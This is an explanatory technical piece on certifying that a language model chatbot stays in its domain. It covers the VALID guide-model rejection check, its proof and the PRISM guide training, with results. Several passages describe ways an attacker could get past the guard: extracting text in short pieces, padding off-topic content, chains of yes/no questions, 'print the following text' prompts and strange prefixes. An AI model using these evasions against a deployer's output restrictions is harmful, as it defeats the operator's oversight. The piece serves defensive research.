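3. Compute L(y | x), the base model's probability for the response, and G(y), the guide's probability for the same response with no prompt.
4. If log₂(L(y | x) / G(y)) is at most kN, release y to the user and stop.
5. Otherwise discard y and go back to step 1. After T discarded responses, abstain.

The base model has already computed the factors of L(y | x) while generating y. The guide reads through the finished response once, and G(y) is again a product with one factor per token:

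G(y) = g(y₁) × g(y₂ | y₁) × … × g(y_N | y₁ … y_N₋₁)

This is the formula for L(y | x) with a different model and without x.

The logarithm has base 2, so the log ratio is in bits. Dividing both sides of step 4 by N shows that k limits the average log ratio per token. With k = 2, the geometric mean of the base model's token probabilities over the response can be up to four times the guide's.

Statisticians have long used likelihood ratios to decide which of two distributions a sample came from, and researchers use them to detect out-of-distribution text. Rejecting a response when the base model gives it a much higher probability than the guide model does also limits how likely any prompt can make an accepted response. A filter that checks only the guide model's probability, G(y), does not set this limit.

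### A worked example

Emde and colleagues illustrate the ratio with two artificial responses, one in domain and one out of domain. The base model gives every token in both a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token a probability of 0.05 in the in-domain response and 0.01 in the other. The table shows VALID applied to 20-token responses, with k = 2 and one attempt.

| | In-domain response | Out-of-domain response |
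|---|---|---|
| L(y \| x) | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ |
| G(y) | 9.5 × 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| Log ratio | 20 bits | 66.4 bits |
| Limit, kN | 40 bits | 40 bits |
| Decision | Accept | Reject |
| Certified bound, 2^(kN) × T × G(y) | 1.05 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻²⁸ |

The base model is equally likely to write either response, so its probabilities don't show which one is off topic. The guide's probabilities for the two responses differ by a factor of five per token, or about 10¹⁴ over 20 tokens.

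The bound for the in-domain response is about a million times higher than its probability under the base model, so it doesn't constrain that response. For the out-of-domain response, the bound is about 90 million times lower.

### Proof of the bound

VALID's theorem covers every prompt x and every response y of N tokens:

M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

To prove it, fix a response y and any prompt x. Let φ be the probability that the check rejects a response drawn for this prompt. The algorithm reaches attempt t only if it has rejected the previous t − 1 draws, which happens with probability φ^(t−1). Let A be 1 if y passes the check under this prompt and 0 otherwise. A isn't random, because x and y determine L(y | x) and G(y).

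1. The certified system can release y at any of the T attempts, so M(y | x) = Σ (t from 1 to T) φ^(t−1) × L(y | x) × A.
2. If A = 0, then M(y | x) = 0. The theorem holds because its right-hand side is never negative.
3. If A = 1, then log₂(L(y | x) / G(y)) ≤ kN. Rearranging gives L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y).
4. Since φ^(t−1) is at most 1, each term of the sum is at most 2^(kN) × G(y).
5. Adding the T terms gives M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y).

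Line 3 removes the bound's dependence on the prompt. A user can choose x to make L(y | x) almost any value between zero and one, but the algorithm releases y only when L(y | x) is below a threshold that depends on k, N and the guide. The guide never receives x, so the threshold is the same for all prompts and there is no need to search for the worst one. The right-hand side of the theorem is therefore an atomic certificate for y, and its largest value over the forbidden set is a domain certificate.

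The next table shows how this affects an attacker who wants the out-of-domain response from the worked example and tries four different prompts. The system still makes one attempt with k = 2.

| Base model's probability per token | L(y \| x) | Decision | M(y \| x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, for example after "Repeat after me" | 0.67 | Reject | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10⁻²⁰ | Reject | 0 |
| 0.04 | 1.1 × 10⁻²⁸ | Accept | 1.1 × 10⁻²⁸ |
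| 0.03 | 3.5 × 10⁻³¹ | Accept | 3.5 × 10⁻³¹ |

An attacker targeting an ordinary model looks for the prompt that makes the desired response most likely. This fails against VALID, which rejects a response that the prompt has made too likely. The attacker has to find a prompt that keeps the response unlikely enough to pass, and even the best such prompt can only raise the response's probability to the bound. Emde and colleagues point out that a successful attacker therefore ends up limiting the risk for the deployer.

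### What the proof assumes

The proof requires L(y | x) in the check to be the probability with which the software actually draws y. Many chatbots run at a low temperature or discard all but the most likely tokens, and both settings change this probability. In the extreme case, the software always picks the most likely token, so it returns the same response to x every time. A check that used the model's unmodified probabilities could pass that response because its computed probability was tiny, even though its real probability was 1. For their medical chatbot, Emde and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 and did not discard any tokens. An operator who wants other settings has to compute L(y | x) under those settings.

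The proof doesn't assume anything about the quality of the guide, so a badly trained guide still gives a correct bound, but the bound may be useless. For example, if the guide gives each token of a 20-token forbidden response a probability of 0.3, the bound with k = 2 and one attempt is 1.2²⁰, or about 38, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. With k = 2, the bound is only informative if the geometric mean of the guide's token probabilities is below one quarter.

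### Why the threshold grows with length

Using the same limit for every response, such as 20 bits in total, would be simpler but works badly because the log ratio is a sum over tokens. If the base model gives each token c times the guide's probability, a response of N tokens has a log ratio of N × log₂ c. In the worked example, log₂ c is 1 bit per token in domain and 3.32 bits per token out of domain.

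| Rule | In-domain responses accepted | Out-of-domain responses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| At most 20 bits in total | Up to 20 tokens | Up to 6 tokens |
| At most 200 bits in total | Up to 200 tokens | Up to 60 tokens |
| At most 2 bits per token | Any length | None |

A fixed threshold on the log ratio rejects legitimate responses for being long and accepts forbidden ones for being short. Raising the threshold lets through more long legitimate responses, but also longer forbidden ones. Emde and colleagues found that the log ratio depended on length in their medical data too, where scaling the threshold with length allowed a straight line to separate the two kinds of response.

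Length still affects the certificate. If ḡ is the guide's geometric mean probability per token, the theorem becomes:

log₂ M(y | x) ≤ N × (k + log₂ ḡ) + log₂ T

When the expression in brackets is negative, longer responses have smaller bounds. For the out-of-domain response in the worked example, the expression is 2 − 6.64 = −4.64, so each extra token reduces the bound by a factor of 25. The bound is about 10⁻⁷ at five tokens and 1.1 × 10⁻²⁸ at 20.

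The certificate is therefore weakest for short responses, and an attacker could exploit this by requesting a long text in pieces. Suppose the attacker requests the 20-token response as four pieces of five tokens, repeating each request until it succeeds before moving on to the next, and the guide's probabilities per token stay the same. The certificate then no longer rules out success after tens of millions of requests. If the attacker instead requests the whole text in one response, the certificate ensures that success is unlikely even after 10²⁷ requests.

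Averaging over tokens also means that a partly off-topic response can pass. If a response mixes the two kinds of token from the worked example, the check accepts it as long as off-topic tokens make up no more than about 43% of the total. A medical chatbot could, in principle, surround a forbidden paragraph with enough ordinary medical text to bring the average below k. Each such mixture has its own atomic certificate, which may be extremely small, but there are very many possible mixtures.

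Emde and colleagues suggest that future versions could learn a more flexible threshold, such as a polynomial in N. The proof would still hold with the new threshold in place of kN, because it doesn't rely on the threshold being proportional to length.

### Attempts and abstentions

The first line of the proof also gives the exact probability of each response. Adding up the powers of φ gives three formulas for a given prompt x:

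M(y | x) = L(y | x) × (1 − φ^T) / (1 − φ) if y passes the check, and 0 otherwise

Probability of abstaining = φ^T

Expected number of attempts = (1 − φ^T) / (1 − φ)

If φ = 1, the system always makes T attempts and then abstains. The same fraction appears in the first and third formulas because each attempt produces y with probability L(y | x). One lemma in the paper gives the condition for passing as L(y | x) ≤ kG(y), but its proof uses L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y), which matches the algorithm.

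The table shows what these formulas give for several rejection probabilities.

| Chance of rejection per draw (φ) | Abstains with T = 1 | Abstains with T = 5 | Expected attempts with T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.001% | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 3.1% | 1.94 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 59.0% | 4.10 |
| 0.99 | 99% | 95.1% | 4.90 |

Allowing five attempts instead of one makes the certified bound five times larger, which hardly matters when the bound is 10⁻²⁸. It also raises the chance that a legitimate question gets an answer from 50% to 97%, if each attempt has a rejection probability of 0.5.

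Off-topic questions require the most computation, because the system usually writes and discards several responses before abstaining. For example, a medical chatbot that is meant to refuse requests for poetry may generate and discard five poems, so its operator pays for more computation than if it had delivered the first one.

These formulas apply to one prompt at a time, and they can mislead if φ is an average over many prompts. Suppose a chatbot with one attempt wrongly abstains on 10% of legitimate questions. Five attempts nearly eliminate the problem if every question has a rejection probability of 0.1, but they don't help if one question in ten is always rejected. Extra attempts also stop helping at temperatures close to zero, because the base model keeps writing the same response.

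Nobody can compute φ exactly, because that would mean checking every possible response. Emde and colleagues suggest estimating it by drawing many responses to the prompt and counting the rejections. If the check rejects 300 out of 1,000, a standard 95% interval for φ is 0.27 to 0.33, and the expected number of attempts with T = 5 is between 1.37 and 1.48. The certificate doesn't need this estimate because it replaces the fraction (1 − φ^T) / (1 − φ) with T, the largest value the fraction can take. It therefore still holds if an attacker chooses a prompt with a very high φ.

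### The bound as a distance between distributions

Emde and colleagues also describe their goal as keeping the system's distribution of responses close to an ideal one. They measure closeness with the Rényi divergence of order infinity, which is the largest log ratio between two distributions P and Q over all responses:

Δ∞(P ‖ Q) = log₂ max over y of P(y) / Q(y)

Where no single largest ratio exists, the definition uses the smallest number that no ratio exceeds.

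The ideal distribution is an imaginary oracle, Ω, that generates in-domain text and assigns zero probability to forbidden responses. If Δ∞(L(· | x) ‖ Ω) ≤ k for every prompt x, then L(y | x) ≤ 2^k × Ω(y) for every response y. The model would never produce a forbidden response, because Ω(y) = 0 for those responses.

An ordinary language model can't meet this condition, because it gives no response a probability of exactly zero and its divergence from the oracle is therefore infinite. Nobody has such an oracle, so VALID replaces Ω with the guide G and uses rejection to limit the ratio. If responses have at most N_max tokens, the theorem bounds the divergence between M and G by kN_max + log₂ T bits, excluding the outcome in which the system abstains.

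Many papers instead measure distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the log ratio over the responses that P produces. This average can be small even when the system sometimes gives a forbidden response. Suppose a system gives a forbidden text in one conversation out of a hundred, while the reference model gives it with probability 10⁻³⁰, and the two otherwise behave almost identically. The log ratio for this text is 93 bits, but the KL divergence is only about 0.9 bits.

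### Origin in copyright protection

VALID adapts an idea from *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023), which aims to stop models from reproducing protected works in their training data. Under US law, a copyright holder has to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. The paper therefore compares a model with one that had no access to the protected work.

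For each protected work C, let safe_C be a model trained without C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x and every protected work C:

Δ(p(· | x) ‖ safe_C(· | x)) ≤ k

The symbol Δ stands for a chosen measure of divergence. With the Rényi divergence above, the definition leads to a bound on any event E, meaning any set of responses:

p(E | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(E | x)

The definition gives p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y | x) for each response, and summing over all responses in E gives the result. For example, if E contains every text substantially similar to a certain poem, and the safe model would produce one by coincidence with probability 10⁻³⁰, a model with k = 20 would do so with probability at most about 10⁻²⁴. With the KL divergence, Vyas and colleagues can prove a similar bound only if the log ratio rarely strays far from its average, and they have to add the probability that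 it does to the bound.

Adding up VALID's atomic certificates in the same way is harder because the factor 2^(kN) changes with length and because the sum requires calculating the total probability that the guide gives to the forbidden set.

Training a separate safe model for every protected work would take far too much computation. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data into two halves and train a model on each. If a work appears only once in the data, one of the two models was not trained on it. In their simplest example, each model has memorised a different text and outputs it half of the time. They take the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each text and rescale the results to add up to one. This removes both memorised texts and keeps what the models have in common.

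CP-k, an algorithm from the same paper, can protect an existing model. It draws a response from the model and accepts it if the log ratio of its probability under the model to its probability under each safe model is at most k. Otherwise, it draws another. The table compares CP-k with VALID.

| | CP-k | VALID |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison model | Safe models that read the prompt | Guide that doesn't read the prompt |
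| Threshold | k bits for the whole response | k bits per token |
| Attempts | Until one succeeds | At most T |
| Factor in the bound | 2^k / ν(x) | 2^(kN) × T |

Here ν(x) is the probability that CP-k accepts a draw for the prompt x, or 1 − φ in the notation used for VALID. Repeating until a draw passes raises the probability of every accepted response by a factor of 1 / ν(x). If k is the median log ratio for the prompt, half of all draws pass and the bound doubles. But if only one draw in a million passes, the bound grows by a factor of a million, and the algorithm needs about a million draws. VALID stops after T attempts, so the factor is at most T for any prompt.

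Vyas and colleagues also describe a smoother version, which accepts a response with a probability equal to the smaller of 1 and 2^k × q(y | x) / p(y | x), where q is the safe model that gives y the lowest probability. Emde and colleagues note that VALID could use a similar rule with the same bound. Responses just above and just below the threshold would then have similar chances of acceptance. In the worked example, the check would accept the out-of-domain response about once in every 90 million times the base model wrote it, instead of never.

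Later work has used and criticised near access-freeness. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) sets a budget for how far a stronger model's whole response can diverge from a model trained only on permissively licensed text, measured mainly by KL divergence. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still enable verbatim copying. It also points out that the definition provides no guarantee when a user sends many prompts. The same weakness lets an attacker collect a forbidden text from VALID in pieces.

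### The price of ignoring the prompt

Because the guide computes the probability of the response alone, without the question, it cannot distinguish a response that is on topic for one question from the same response given to a question where it is off topic. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax-advice chatbot. The guide gives "Once a year" the same probability whether it answers "How often is a tax report due?", where it is a good answer, or "How often should I shower?", where it is terrible advice.

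The check uses the prompt through L(y | x), but this doesn't prevent the mistake. If "Once a year" passes after the tax question, it will also pass after any prompt that gives it an equal or lower L(y | x). The certificate doesn't cover the mistake either, because "Once a year" belongs to the target domain whatever the question.

Emde and colleagues faced the same ambiguity in their medical experiment. "10 million people every year" can answer a geography question or describe how common a disease is. They removed responses that were not clearly out of domain and, when applying the method, focused on responses of at least ten tokens. They argue that modern models usually write more than that, but a user can always ask for a one-word answer. A medical chatbot could give forbidden information about tax fraud by answering a series of yes-or-no questions, even though no single "Yes" or "No" would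 be a forbidden response.

One proposed remedy is to fine-tune the base model to be as explicit as possible, so that it repeats the subject of the question in its response. "You should shower once a year" has eight tokens, including the full stop and the end marker, so the limit with k = 2 is 16 bits. Suppose the base model gives "shower" a probability of 0.9 after the question about showering, and the tax guide gives it one in a million. This token alone adds almost 20 bits, so the check rejects the response unless other tokens have negative log ratios.

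The remedy depends on the base model continuing to give explicit answers, and a user may be able to prompt it to stop. The remedy can also cause more false rejections, for example of answers about rare diseases, because an explicit answer names the disease. The base model has the name in its context and might give it a probability of 0.9, while the guide might give it 0.0001. The name then adds 13 bits, about a third of the total allowance for a 20-token answer.

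Emde and colleagues also expect that a small guide will often fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, such as an instruction to take a medicine with food and one not to. They describe VALID as a way of "shushing" a model rather than aligning it with the deployer's values.

Letting the guide read the prompt would solve the problem with "Once a year", because the guide could give the response a low probability after a question about showering. But the bound would become 2^(kN) × T × G(y | x), which depends on x again. To certify the system, the deployer would have to find the largest value of G(y | x) over all prompts, which is the same problem that made the base model impossible to certify.

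Vyas and colleagues describe how an attacker could exploit this with the prompt "print the following text: C", where C is the protected text itself. Even a safe model that never saw C in training will print it, so near access-freeness provides no protection. They consider this reasonable for copyright, since the user already had the text, and compare it to pasting the text into a word processor. A deployer who wants to keep a chatbot on topic can't take the same view, because a chatbot that repeats insults embarrasses the company even if the user wrote them.

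In the worked example, suppose the guide reads this prompt and gives each token of the out-of-domain response a probability of 0.9, while the base model gives each one 0.98. The log ratio is only 0.12 bits per token, far below the threshold of 2. The system would release the forbidden response 67% of the time, whereas it would never release it for the same prompt if the guide didn't read the prompt.

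An attacker can still influence the guide indirectly, because the guide's probability for each token depends on the earlier tokens in the response. The attacker could prompt the base model to begin its response with a strange string that raises the guide's probabilities for the text after it. Emde and colleagues consider this difficult, since the attacker sees only whether the system accepts a response and the guide wasn't trained on the forbidden material. The theorem also covers such a response, but its bound uses the guide's probability for the entire text, including the string, so a certificate computed for the forbidden text alone doesn't apply.

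## Training the guide model

VALID's bound is correct with any guide, but it is only useful if the guide gives forbidden responses low probabilities, because the bound on each response is proportional to G(y). The guide also needs to give in-domain responses probabilities that aren't far below the base model's. Otherwise the operator has to raise the threshold k to accept them, which loosens the bound on every response.

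In the earlier worked example, the base model gives every token a probability of 0.1, and the guide gives each token 0.05 in domain and 0.01 out of domain. The lowest k that accepts the in-domain response is 1, which gives a bound of about 10⁻³⁴ on the 20-token forbidden response. If better training raises the guide's in-domain probability to 0.08 per token, k can fall to 0.32 and the bound becomes about 12,000 times smaller. Lowering the guide's probability for each forbidden token from 0.01 to 0.00625 instead would reduce the bound by the same factor.

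A guide only scores finished text, so it can do both without being able to answer a question. A medical guide that can't determine whether a drug works may still be good enough, as long as it predicts medical prose much better than prose about geography.

### Training from scratch

Emde and colleagues start with random parameters and train the guide only on in-domain text. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss:

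CE = −E_in[log G(y)]

E_in is the average over the in-domain training examples. Forbidden text doesn't appear in this formula, but it still gets low probabilities because the probabilities of all responses can't add up to more than one, and because training doesn't teach the guide the vocabulary and facts of other subjects. In the medical data, the gap between the guide's log-likelihoods for in-domain and forbidden responses widened with response length.

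The three guides use the architecture of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI published in 2019.

| | Shakespeare | Computer-science news | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide's parameters | 33.7 million | 109.3 million | 184 million |
| Guide's layers | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Guide's training text | Shakespeare's plays | Computer-science posts from the 20 Newsgroups dataset | About 200,000 question-and-answer pairs from PubMedQA, then answers by the base model |
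| Base model | Gemma 2 (2B), fine-tuned on the plays | Gemma 2 (2B), fine-tuned on the posts | Llama 3 (8B) |
| Forbidden test text | Film reviews, a sentence-inference benchmark, the Bible | The same, plus posts on other subjects | General-knowledge questions and answers |

The two smaller guides are less capable than their parameter counts suggest. The Shakespeare guide has 33.7 million parameters, but about 33 million of them are the 128 numbers it stores for each of Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens, which leaves less than a million for everything else.

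A guide can also learn to recognise the formatting of its training text instead of its subject. The newsgroup posts were full of stray characters, so Emde and colleagues had a Llama model clean them without changing the wording. In the Shakespeare data, they removed extra line breaks and changed the characters' names from capitals to title case. These changes made the forbidden text harder to detect, but a deployer should do the same, because a chatbot's forbidden responses will normally have the same formatting as its legitimate ones.

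The medical guide needed a second stage of training because people wrote the answers in PubMedQA, whereas a deployed guide scores text generated by the base model. The guide also has to score a response without the question as context. Emde and colleagues therefore used Llama 3 to answer 100,000 of the PubMedQA questions and fine-tuned the guide on these answers alone, with only a start marker in front. The two stages took about two hours in total on eight H100 GPUs.

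Emde and colleagues also trained smaller medical guides with 27 million and 60 million parameters, and compared them with the largest guide using the constriction ratio. This is a response's estimated probability under the base model divided by the certified bound on its probability. When k was set to reject 10% of legitimate responses, the median ratio for forbidden responses was 10²⁴ for the 27-million-parameter guide, 10³⁵ for the 60-million-parameter guide and 10³³ for the largest. Emde and colleagues suspect that the largest guide overfitted its limited training data. It still gave the best domain certificates, which depend on the worst forbidden response in the test set instead of the median one.

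### Using the guide alone

A deployer might consider using a guide trained only on medical text to answer questions instead of the base model. Emde and colleagues tested this idea on CharTask, a toy dataset they created. Each sequence contains random characters, four letters that specify a task, and the result. In "5 3 6 S R A E 3 5 6", the letter S comes first, so the task is to sort the numbers.

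An ordinary guide can't perform such tasks because it isn't trained to answer prompts. Emde and colleagues therefore trained a variant on a million complete sorting sequences and compared it with a general model trained on four million sequences covering all the tasks. The variant produced a valid sequence 60% to 67% of the time, depending on prompt length, and the general model 91% to 93%.

This is weak evidence about real chatbots. The general model had twice as many layers as the variant and more training data, and Emde and colleagues didn't measure how well a specialised model of the medical guide's size answers medical questions. However, a model with 184 million parameters trained on 200,000 examples is unlikely to match Llama 3.

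Using the guide alone would also remove the guarantee, because a model that answers questions has to take the prompt as input. The model might still lack the knowledge to give useful advice on tax fraud, but the operator would have no bound that covers every prompt.

### Starting from a pretrained model

Many deployers don't have 200,000 in-domain examples. *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proposes PRISM, which keeps VALID's check but adapts an existing language model as the guide. The guide is Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, and the base model is again Llama 3 with eight billion.

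A pretrained model already gives in-domain text high probabilities, but it does the same for most other text. If it gave every token in the worked example a probability of 0.08, no value of k could separate the two responses. PRISM therefore also trains the guide on examples it should reject.

Zhang and colleagues use 20,000 in-domain pairs from PubMedQA and about 20,000 out-of-domain examples from three sources:

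- 5,800 general-knowledge questions and answers from SQuAD, the dataset that Emde and colleagues used for testing.
- 6,800 exchanges from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.
- 6,800 instructions and responses that a larger Llama model generated with a method called Magpie. These resemble what the base model would write on other subjects.

The medical guide by Emde and colleagues was used to remove medical entries from the Magpie data, though some may remain. Training updated only about 5.6 million additional parameters and took less than 24 hours on an A100 GPU.

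### Four training objectives

Zhang and colleagues compare four loss functions. In the formulas below, E_out is the average over the out-of-domain training examples, R is a fixed reference model that keeps the guide from changing too much during training, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1.

**Gradient ascent (PRISM-GA)** adds the log-likelihood of out-of-domain text to the cross-entropy loss:

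GA = CE + E_out[log G(y)]

Minimising this loss raises the probability of in-domain responses and lowers that of out-of-domain ones. The second term has no minimum because log G(y) can decrease without bound, and the push to lower the probability of out-of-domain text does not weaken as that probability falls. Too much training could therefore damage the guide's general language ability. Zhang and colleagues trained this variant for one pass through the data.

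**Negative preference optimisation (PRISM-NPO)** comes from research on making models forget parts of their training data. It replaces the second term with one that levels off:

NPO = CE + (2/β) × E_out[log(1 + (G(y)/R(y))^β)]

The pressure to lower log G(y) is 2r^β / (1 + r^β) times as strong as under gradient ascent, where r = G(y)/R(y). At the start of training r = 1, so the two are equally strong. With β = 0.1, the value used in the main experiments, the pressure falls to 22% of that strength once the response is 2³⁰ times less likely under G than under the reference model, and to 0.2% once it is 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely.

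**Direct preference optimisation (PRISM-DPO)** is a standard method for training chatbots to prefer one answer over another. Here, each pair consists of a random in-domain response w and a random out-of-domain response v:

DPO = −E[log σ(β log(G(w)/R(w)) − β log(G(v)/R(v)))]

This loss depends only on the gap between v and w, so training can reduce it by making both responses less likely, as long as v falls further than w. Lower in-domain probabilities then require a higher k. The gradient shrinks as the gap widens, at the same rate as in NPO. With β = 0.1, further training can reduce the loss only slightly once the gap has widened by 100 bits.

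**Binary classification (PRISM-BC)** replaces the model's next-token output with a single score s(y) for the whole response. With z = 1 for in-domain examples and z = 0 for the others, the loss is:

BC = −E[z log σ(s(y)) + (1 − z) log(1 − σ(s(y)))]

The paper omits the logarithm from the first term, which seems to be a misprint. Training raises in-domain scores and lowers out-of-domain scores. The score replaces the guide's likelihood in the check, but it isn't the probability of the response, and this difference affects what the certificate means.

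The constriction ratios differ accordingly. Zhang and colleagues report them as logarithms, apparently in base 10, as Emde and colleagues do. On test data similar to the training data, the median for forbidden responses was about 15,000 for gradient ascent, 94 for NPO and 48 for DPO, compared with 183 for a VALID guide trained from scratch on the same 20,000 in-domain pairs. A value of 15,000 means the bound is 10¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ times smaller than the base model's estimated probability. A value this large reflects how long training pushed in one direction more than any practical difference in safety.

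NPO and DPO therefore gave looser bounds than VALID for a typical forbidden response, even though they separated the two kinds of response better. Zhang and colleagues attribute the looser bounds to the reference model, and their test of DPO with other values of β supports this. Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.001 raised the median log constriction ratio from 48 to 892 and the false rejection rate from 1.6% to 3.7%, while the F1 score stayed almost the same (0.979 and 0.978). With β = 0.5, the F1 score fell to 0.808 and the false rejection rate reached 15.8%.

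### Detection results

Zhang and colleagues tested how well each guide separates legitimate from forbidden responses when the system makes one attempt. The table shows the F1 scores. "Known data" means new examples from the sources used in training, first with the responses in the datasets and then with responses the base model generated for the same prompts.

| Guide | Known data, dataset responses | Known data, generated responses | LMSYS-Chat | WildChat | Medical misinformation |
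|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Llama 3.2 (1B) | 0.319 | 0.150 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.724 |
| VALID, 20,000 pairs | 0.962 | 0.912 | 0.918 | 0.953 | 0.585 |
| VALID, 200,000 pairs | 0.947 | 0.904 | 0.916 | 0.968 | 0.637 |
| PRISM-GA | 0.976 | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.987 | 0.719 |
| PRISM-NPO | 0.984 | 0.960 | 0.971 | 0.970 | 0.703 |
| PRISM-DPO | 0.979 | 0.945 | 0.959 | 0.961 | 0.717 |
| PRISM-BC | 1.0 | 0.950 | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.799 |

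Pretraining alone isn't enough. The untuned model's AUROC on the known data was 0.286 with dataset responses, well below the 0.5 of random guessing, so the log ratio was usually higher for legitimate responses than for forbidden ones. A likely reason is that the two Llama models were trained on similar material and agree closely on everyday text, but less closely on biomedical research.

Responses generated by the base model are a better test of a deployed system than responses from the datasets. PRISM-BC rejected all the forbidden dataset responses and 0.1% of the legitimate ones. With generated responses, it rejected 98.5% of the forbidden ones and 8.6% of the legitimate ones. The share of legitimate responses that PRISM-GA rejected rose less, from 1.6% to 3.1%.

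The training data may explain the drop for PRISM-BC. PubMedQA supplied all the in-domain examples, while ChatGPT or a Llama model wrote about 70% of the out-of-domain ones. A classifier could reduce its loss partly by learning to recognise machine-written text, and would then reject good medical answers because a machine wrote them. Adding the base model's own medical answers to the in-domain examples, as Emde and colleagues did, might prevent this.

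LMSYS-Chat and WildChat contain real conversations with chatbots, and neither was part of the training data. Zhang and colleagues removed medical conversations and took 1,000 of the remaining conversations from each. On LMSYS-Chat, all four PRISM guides beat both VALID guides. On WildChat, only PRISM-BC and PRISM-GA were clearly ahead. PRISM-NPO barely beat the VALID guide with 200,000 pairs, and PRISM-DPO scored slightly lower. WildChat also resembles some of the training data, because it consists of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the ShareGPT training examples are conversations with ChatGPT.

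For the misinformation test, Zhang and colleagues reversed the correct answers to PubMedQA questions and had a Llama model write convincing explanations for the false ones. PRISM-BC did best, with an F1 of 0.799 and an AUROC of 0.924. The untuned model had a higher AUROC (0.841) than either VALID guide (0.737 and 0.801). If the test contained equal numbers of true and false answers, a model that rejected every answer would have an F1 of 0.667, which is higher than either VALID guide's.

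Zhang and colleagues conclude that a guide trained from scratch on limited data captures meaning and facts poorly. This is plausible, but the same result could arise because a Llama model wrote the false explanations. The Llama base model would tend to give such text a high probability, which raises the log ratio. A fairer test would have the same model write explanations for the true answers too. The false answers are also on topic, so rejecting them goes beyond what a domain certificate guarantees.

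The appendices add three further tests:

- **Mathematics.** The VALID guide with 200,000 pairs often accepted mathematics questions. On a set of 900, its F1 score was 0.937, while every PRISM guide reached at least 0.996. When a Llama model disguised 100 questions as medical stories, VALID's F1 score fell to 0.482 and PRISM-BC's was 1.0. The low score partly reflects the small number of forbidden examples. VALID rejected 86% of the disguised questions, but it also rejected 17% of about 1,000 legitimate responses, so most of its rejections were wrong.
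- **Shakespeare.** PRISM-BC scored 1.0, PRISM-GA 0.997 and VALID 0.968. PRISM-DPO was slightly worse than VALID at 0.961. The paper also announces results for code generation, but the appendix doesn't contain them.
- **A different guide.** With Qwen3, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, PRISM-BC still had an F1 score of 0.999. PRISM-GA's fell to 0.943 and its false rejection rate was 10.4%. Zhang and colleagues call the two guides' performance similar, which is true only for PRISM-BC.

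All these F1 scores may be somewhat optimistic. The paper describes choosing the threshold k once on validation data and keeping it for the tests, but its appendices list a different value for each test set, ranging from 3.6 to 4.8 for the larger VALID guide. A deployer has to set k before seeing what users and attackers will ask. The AUROC values don't have this problem because they don't depend on a particular threshold.

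The comparison also doesn't show why PRISM does better. Its guides differ from VALID's in both starting from a pretrained model and training on out-of-domain examples. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a pretrained guide tuned only on in-domain text, or a guide trained from scratch with out-of-domain examples. Either could produce much of the improvement.

### The effect of more in-domain data

The VALID guide trained on 200,000 pairs did no better than the one trained on 20,000 on most measures for known data. Zhang and colleagues also trained guides from scratch on smaller subsets and found no steady improvement with more data.

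| In-domain pairs | Threshold k, generated responses | F1, generated responses | F1, dataset responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 7.8 | 0.899 | 0.966 |
| 10,000 | 7.1 | 0.909 | 0.969 |
| 15,000 | 6.6 | 0.916 | 0.971 |
| 20,000 | 6.2 | 0.912 | 0.962 |
| 200,000 | 3.7 | 0.904 | 0.947 |

The results suggest that a model trained from scratch needs far more data before it improves consistently. The differences are small and there is only one result per size, so some could be due to chance.

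The thresholds fell steadily as the datasets grew, which suggests that the extra data helped the guides predict legitimate responses. A lower threshold k should tighten the bound, but the median log constriction ratio was 264 with both 15,000 and 200,000 pairs. The guides' probabilities for forbidden responses must therefore have risen by about as much as the threshold fell. Training on more medical text also improves a guide's predictions of ordinary English, and so of all fluent text.

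### Choosing between the two approaches

Training from scratch suits a deployer who has plenty of in-domain text and whose forbidden subjects are very unlike that text, such as tax fraud for a medical chatbot. It requires no examples of forbidden responses, so the deployer doesn't have to think of every forbidden subject. The guide is also small and quick to run.

A pretrained guide makes more sense when in-domain data is scarce or when forbidden responses resemble legitimate ones in style and vocabulary. The clinic's booking assistant, which has to turn away questions about diagnosis, is one example. Zhang and colleagues point out that out-of-domain examples are usually easy to collect, because a deployer can remove the in-domain conversations from a general chat dataset. But a pretrained guide already predicts text on most subjects well, and training may leave its probabilities high for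 subjects unlike those in the examples.

Among the PRISM variants, gradient ascent best suits deployers who want the bound to be based on an actual likelihood. Binary classification usually separates responses best, and it lost very little accuracy in a certified medical benchmark, but the meaning of its score has to be considered separately.

A deployer who later changes the domain will probably have to retrain the classifier. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, fine-tuned language models on several classification tasks, each with its own prompt. The models partly generalised to new tasks in neighbouring domains, but they sometimes failed to follow a completely different classification prompt when the texts came from the training domain. Mixing general instruction-following examples into the training data reduced these failures.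 PRISM-BC doesn't take instructions, so changing the boundary between allowed and forbidden responses requires new labels.

### Recognising a poor guide

The simplest way to check a guide is to plot the log ratio per token for legitimate and forbidden responses. If the two groups overlap heavily, every threshold will either reject many legitimate responses or accept many forbidden ones. Accepting legitimate responses may also require a k so high that the bounds on forbidden ones exceed 1.

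The plot should use responses of similar length. In the medical data, the forbidden responses were much shorter than the legitimate ones, and short responses have higher likelihoods whatever their subject. Emde and colleagues resampled both groups to have the same distribution of lengths, between 15 and 38 tokens, and the certified bounds for the two groups then separated much more clearly. In another dataset, the same correction could show that a guide which seemed to work was mostly separating responses by length.

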